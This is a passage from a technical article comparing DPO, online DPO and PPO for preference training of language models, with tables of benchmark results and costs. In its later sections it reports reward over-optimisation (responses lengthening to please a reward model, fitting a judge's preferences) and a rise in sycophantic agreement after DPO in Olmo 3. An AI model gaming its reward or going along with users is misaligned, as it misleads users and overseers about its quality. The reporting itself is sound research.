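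AuxDPO still ranked test pairs better than DPO in all 12 comparisons, which used three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects. The model scored 25.4% before preference training.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
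| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when only the last layer or a small set of added parameters was trainable, as one would expect if it compensates for limited capacity. However, it used more memory, reserving about 81 gigabytes on most of the GPUs in the 8B runs, compared with about 26 for DPO.

### Which method wins when a model is too limited?

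In the three-response example, the policy was limited but the reward model was not. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work through the other combinations. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judge each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
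|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | DPO and RLHF are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't express the optimum | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If the reward model is too limited but the policy is not, RLHF loses information that DPO would have kept. For example, a small reward model that can judge tone but not accuracy would lead PPO to optimise tone, however capable the policy is.

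If neither the reward model nor the implicit reward can represent the true reward exactly, the comparison depends on which is closer to it on the responses that matter. When the two can express exactly the same rewards, DPO and RLHF still reach the same policy, because they arrive at the same approximation. Online DPO can beat both in this case, because it compares responses that the current policy produces and so uses the model's limited capacity to fit those.

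Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't always make up for a policy that is too limited. Shi and colleagues construct a case where online DPO remains worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its loss close to the RLHF objective.

They argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be the limiting factor. A reward model only has to score finished responses. At each token, the optimal policy also has to reflect the value of everything that could follow, as with choosing A in the earlier "A X" example. That value depends on both the reward and the probabilities the reference model gives to the possible continuations.

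### Why a sparse reward can take fewer labels

Because of this extra burden, DPO can also need more data. Shi and colleagues study a task in which the model writes two tokens. A vector of d numbers, called features, describes each possible first token, but the token's direct reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only k of these features. Reward model training can exploit this sparsity by searching for a solution that uses few features.

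DPO has to fit the first token's reward plus the value of the second token that is likely to follow. That value can depend on all d features, so the sparsity disappears. With n preference pairs, the squared errors in the estimated reward gaps are roughly

$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is 69, so DPO needs about 14 times as many pairs as RLHF for the same accuracy, ignoring constants. Neither model is misspecified, so both would reach the right answer with unlimited data.

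The proof covers only two tokens, assumes that the second token's reward weights are known, and fits the reward model with an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical when d is large. For a practical alternative, Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of about √(k log d/n). Their lower bound on DPO's error holds only when n is at least about d². With a million pairs in the example, the practical estimator's bound is 0.008 and the DPO rate is 0.001, so the theorem doesn't show that the practical estimator beats DPO. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't search for sparse solutions.

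Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, fit the general pattern. The researchers trained a DPO model and a reward model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for the better and the safer response. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model increasingly outperformed the DPO model's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

They also tested the limited-model cases, using a published harmlessness model as the true reward and comparing RLHF with online DPO. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with a limited policy and the true reward, while online DPO did better with a full policy and a limited reward model. Online DPO also did better when both were limited, which they attribute to the especially weak reward model. When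 neither was limited, RLHF's advantage grew as they scaled up the reward from 0.4 to 4. Scaling up the reward has the same effect on the optimum as lowering β, so even two methods with the same optimum can produce different policies in training when the penalty is weak.

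## How does DPO compare with reinforcement learning in practice?

Most comparisons since 2024 have found that reinforcement learning performs better than DPO trained on a fixed dataset. The gap averages less than a point across a broad set of benchmarks but is much larger on hard programming problems. On maths and chat, it mostly disappears if DPO trains on new responses from the current policy.

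### What "RL-free" means

Rafailov and colleagues call DPO an "RL-free" algorithm. It trains without generating text, using a value model or estimating a policy gradient. A policy gradient is the change in parameters that would raise the average reward, and reinforcement learning estimates it from scored samples. DPO's responses are fixed, so ordinary differentiation gives the gradient of its loss.

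"Training without reinforcement learning" describes DPO's procedure, but the goal is still to maximise reward minus a KL penalty. The phrase fits online versions of DPO only loosely, because they bring back text generation during training and usually a reward model.

### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first task, GPT-2 Large had to write positive continuations of the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward. The researchers did 22 training runs across several methods, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO and a target KL between 3 and 12 for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model.

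Plotting these measurements gives each method's frontier, the highest reward it reached at each KL divergence. DPO's frontier was above PPO's throughout, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a fitted reward model. When the true reward is known, the exact solution to the RLHF objective has the highest reward possible at its KL divergence. Since DPO got more reward at the same KL, the PPO baseline must have stopped well short of that solution, although the researchers had tuned it.

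The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, both at a sampling temperature of 0. PPO's win rate fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's was much more stable. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%.

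In a direct comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they didn't. This change in GPT-4's instructions shifted the result by 7 points, more than the 4-point gap between the methods' win rates.

The third task, dialogue, had no useful PPO baseline. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia 2.8B model. As a rough substitute, they generated 128 responses per prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better, with a fraction of the computation needed to generate 128 responses.

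### Stronger PPO baselines

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show how much a PPO baseline depends on its settings. They trained Code Llama 34B on two sets of competitive programming problems and added three changes to a basic version of PPO, one after another. The table gives the share of problems solved within 5 attempts on APPS and within 1,000 on CodeContests:

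| Training | APPS, introductory level | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% | 21.4% |

Normalising rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard mean and spread. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point for the whole run. Basic PPO made the model worse than it was before training, and a researcher who tested only that version would have concluded that PPO doesn't work for code. The same changes made little difference on Anthropic's dialogue data.

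With all three changes, PPO generally beat both DPO and iterative DPO:

| Task and measure | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues, score from a separate reward model | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory level | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
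| CodeContests, 10 submissions chosen from 1,000 programs | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The first three rows are for Llama 2 7B and the last two for Code Llama 34B. When GPT-4 compared the dialogue responses directly, it preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

DPO's safety score depended heavily on the starting model and the choice of preference pairs. Starting from a model fine-tuned only on general instructions, DPO reached 55% safe responses and PPO reached 99.5%. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO's score to 72%. Then dropping pairs of two unsafe responses raised it to 81%, and also dropping pairs of two safe responses raised it to 96% but made the model much less helpful. The gains from filtering fit the earlier evidence on likelihood displacement, in which pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals caused most of the harm.

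DPO's score of zero on CodeContests should be interpreted cautiously. The two methods had different information, since DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs, while PPO learned from the results of running test cases on its own programs. The DPO model also wrote meaningless fragments of code, which suggests that its training failed completely.

Iterative DPO used test results for the model's own programs, but it still lowered both scores. On APPS, the researchers sampled five programs per problem, and if all five failed, they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. In those pairs, the model's own program was always the rejected one, so DPO may have learned to tell the model's writing from someone else's instead of learning what makes a program correct. This is only a guess, but it would help explain why DPO does much better in the maths experiments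 below, which skip problems without a correct response.

### A comparison on equal data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, gave both methods the same labelled pairs and the same starting model, Tülu 2 13B. They used five datasets and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks. The last three columns show PPO's score minus DPO's, in points:

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
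|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on every dataset. The overall difference of 0.7 points is statistically significant but small. Its coding advantage is consistent. Its average safety advantage of 2.3 points comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO training made the model much less safe.

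The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Ivison and colleagues also report averages of 62.2 and 61.7 for what they describe as the same PPO set-up, so repeated runs may differ by almost as much as the two methods do.

PPO can also use a separate reward model and unlabelled prompts, which offline DPO can't. A reward model with 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8 and its accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, from 53% to 58%. Adding unlabelled prompts also helped when they matched the test. With the same reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, accuracy reached 62%, up from 46% before preference training. Offline DPO would need labelled pairs of responses for those prompts.

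### How online DPO works

Online DPO can use a larger reward model and unlabelled prompts in the same way, because it makes new pairs throughout training. One round goes like this:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model, a judge model or an automatic answer checker assesses them. A good response and a bad one become the preference pair. If all the responses are equally good, the software skips the prompt.
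3. A gradient step lowers the DPO loss on these pairs, with the usual comparison to a reference model.
4. The updated policy writes the responses for the next batch.

In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, each batch had 192 prompts with two responses each. The judge compared each pair in both orders to counter position bias, and the software discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. The reference model in the loss stayed frozen.

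Iterative DPO follows the same steps in larger blocks. It generates pairs for a whole dataset, trains on all of them, and only then generates new ones.

### How much fresh samples help

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat online and offline training as two ends of a scale. One copy of the model generates responses while another trains, and the generator receives the trained weights every s steps. Training is fully online when s = 1, offline when s is infinite, and semi-online in between.

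They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on maths problems, with an automatic answer checker, and on chat prompts, with a reward model of 8 billion parameters. The MATH-500 column below is for the maths runs, and the other two are for the chat runs:

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
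| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

On MATH-500, offline DPO gained 6 points and online DPO gained 11. The starting model wrote the responses for the offline run, so this gap shows the value of generating new responses during training. Refreshing the generator only once every 100 steps was enough to close the gap. The differences among the refreshed runs, including the one between DPO and GRPO, are within the noise.

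The chat results are more mixed. Refreshing every 10 steps closed 95% of the gap between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but only 39% on Arena-Hard. Online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it on Arena-Hard. A win rate of 83% against GPT-4 Turbo is surprisingly high for a model of this size, and probably reflects a good fit to the judge's preferences as well as better answers.

The chat runs couldn't go as long without a refresh. One pass through the 1,000 prompts took only 32 steps, and the researchers found s = 100 too unstable. They also saw sudden divergence in DPO runs more generally and reduced it by raising Adam's constant ε. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses didn't help in the maths runs, where those responses had lost little probability.

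Fresh samples don't prevent over-optimisation. In the chat runs, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer ones higher, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks together avoided this loss. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 57.3%, and chat scores were at least as high as before. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the gold judge's rating of the policy rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460.

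Their results also show that the most accurate judge isn't necessarily the best one to train with. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak rating. The two kinds of judge had different training, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

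### Why do fresh samples help?

The benefit of fresh samples is puzzling if a reward model labels them, because the reward model learned from the same human judgements as offline DPO. Processing data can't add information about what the data measure, a result called the data-processing inequality. Generating more text and scoring it with the reward model therefore adds no information about what people prefer.

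*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested five explanations for that gap. The researchers used the IPO loss for both online and offline training and changed only the source of the responses. An 11-billion-parameter preference model provided the ground truth for preferences, and most policies had 770 million parameters. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, even though the researchers had tuned only the offline runs separately for this comparison.

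| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of responses | Train offline on all the online run's pairs, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Reward models classify pairs better than policies do | Compare each policy's accuracy with its win rate | Reward models were more accurate, but a policy's accuracy didn't predict its win rate |
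| Losses that contrast two responses cause the problem | Train on the preferred response alone | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Increase the policy to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

In the first and most informative test, training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, but training on them in random order lost most of the benefit. The policy seems to learn best from responses close to what it would currently write. Shuffling the pairs a little did no harm, which fits the success of semi-online DPO. Offline training also improved when the starting model had written at least one response in each pair.

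For larger policies, training on shuffled data came closer to matching online training on two of three tasks. For models of today's size, the range of responses may therefore matter more and their order less.

Swamy and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the DPO loss, using Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same human labels. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed the preference pair. Online DPO beat offline DPO with the same settings and number of gradient steps. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

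They then tested several of their own explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Online DPO still improved the offline policy when all the original pairs came from a single model, so the gap doesn't depend on the reward model having unusually varied data. Weak regularisation can't fully explain the gap, because both methods used the same penalty.

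### Is checking easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response can be much simpler than writing a good one. To check a route through a maze, for example, you only have to see that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one you have to make the right choice at every junction.

The argument has three steps. First, neural networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. Second, if people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn that rule from limited data. Third, reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches all the policies that the network can represent, including many that fit the labels by following a complicated rule that people don't use.

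They prove that DPO would find the same policy as RLHF if it could search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, provided the network can represent the solution. Nobody has an easy way to impose that restriction directly, so training a reward model first is a practical way to get its effect. Their equivalence result still holds, because it applies only when both methods search the same set of rewards, whereas training a reward model in effect searches a smaller set.

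When reward models picked the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them. On held-out pairs, ordinary reward models were more accurate than models that score a response by adding up token log-probabilities, and including DPO's reference model in the score lowered accuracy further.

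The size result doesn't hold for every task. Raychev and colleagues found that judges larger than the policy continued to improve its stories, and Ivison and colleagues found that a bigger reward model clearly helped in maths. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment described earlier shows that a hard generation task doesn't always make the implicit reward worse. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The sparse-reward analysis by Shi and colleagues supports the general idea, since a simple reward can take far fewer labels to learn than the policy that maximises it.

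### Where DPO is used now

Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a maths answer or runs tests on code. This avoids the errors of a fitted reward model but works only for tasks with checkable answers. Several open models use DPO just before this stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were both trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

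OLMo 2 was also trained with reinforcement learning after DPO. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this final stage consistently improved the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the developers switched to GRPO, which removed the need for a reward model.

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the clearest evidence for keeping DPO as a step before reinforcement learning. The developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, starting from either the supervised model or the DPO model. Starting from the DPO model gave the best overall results. On benchmarks that reinforcement learning didn't improve, such as AlpacaEval, the DPO model often scored higher at the start and remained ahead. DPO can therefore teach qualities that an answer checker doesn't measure, as well as provide a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

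Olmo 3's preference data differ greatly from the fresh samples that work best in the experiments above. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. This method, called delta learning, needs no judge because it assumes that the larger model's response is better. A GPT judge labeled another 125,000 pairs. The developers use DPO as an offline step that takes relatively little compute, and the model learns from its own responses in the next stage.

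Preference data can have side effects. Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what the user says) more than doubled after DPO, and the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the delta-learning pairs alone. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker puts little pressure on a model to lose such a habit if the habit doesn't affect the answers being checked.

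Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all come from the Allen Institute for AI, so they don't show how common this sequence is elsewhere. Lanchantin and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, was trained with GRPO on both checkable and other tasks.

### What each method costs

Ivison and colleagues give the most direct comparison of training time. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took 9 hours with DPO. With PPO it took 3 days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, so the total was roughly nine times as long. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

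They also tried to speed PPO up by generating responses to more prompts at once:

| Method | Prompts per batch | Responses per prompt | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| PPO | 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |
| PPO | 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| DPO | – | – | 9 hours | 61.0 |

The PPO times leave out the reward model. The fastest version of PPO took only a little longer than DPO, but it lost most of PPO's advantage over DPO. These figures are from 2024, and faster generation software would change them.

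As calculated in the first section, PPO needs the most memory for its models, and DPO and GRPO need about as much as each other. But each DPO update processes only two responses per prompt, while GRPO usually processes a larger group, which takes more memory.

The engineering effort is harder to measure. PPO has more parts that can fail, and some of the fixes are obscure. When Ivison and colleagues increased the batch size, the value model's predictions went out of date before the policy had finished training on the batch, which badly destabilised the run. They had to recompute the predictions for each small group of responses. They also set the KL coefficient to 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger one. DPO needed tuning as well, and they tried three values of β and three learning rates.

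Online DPO has no value model, but it needs a system for generating and labelling text during training. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation in each single-task run. Semi-online training is easier to run efficiently because the generator doesn't have to wait for every update. With s = 100, it can generate the responses for the next 100 steps in parallel, and on the maths problems this didn't measurably reduce accuracy.
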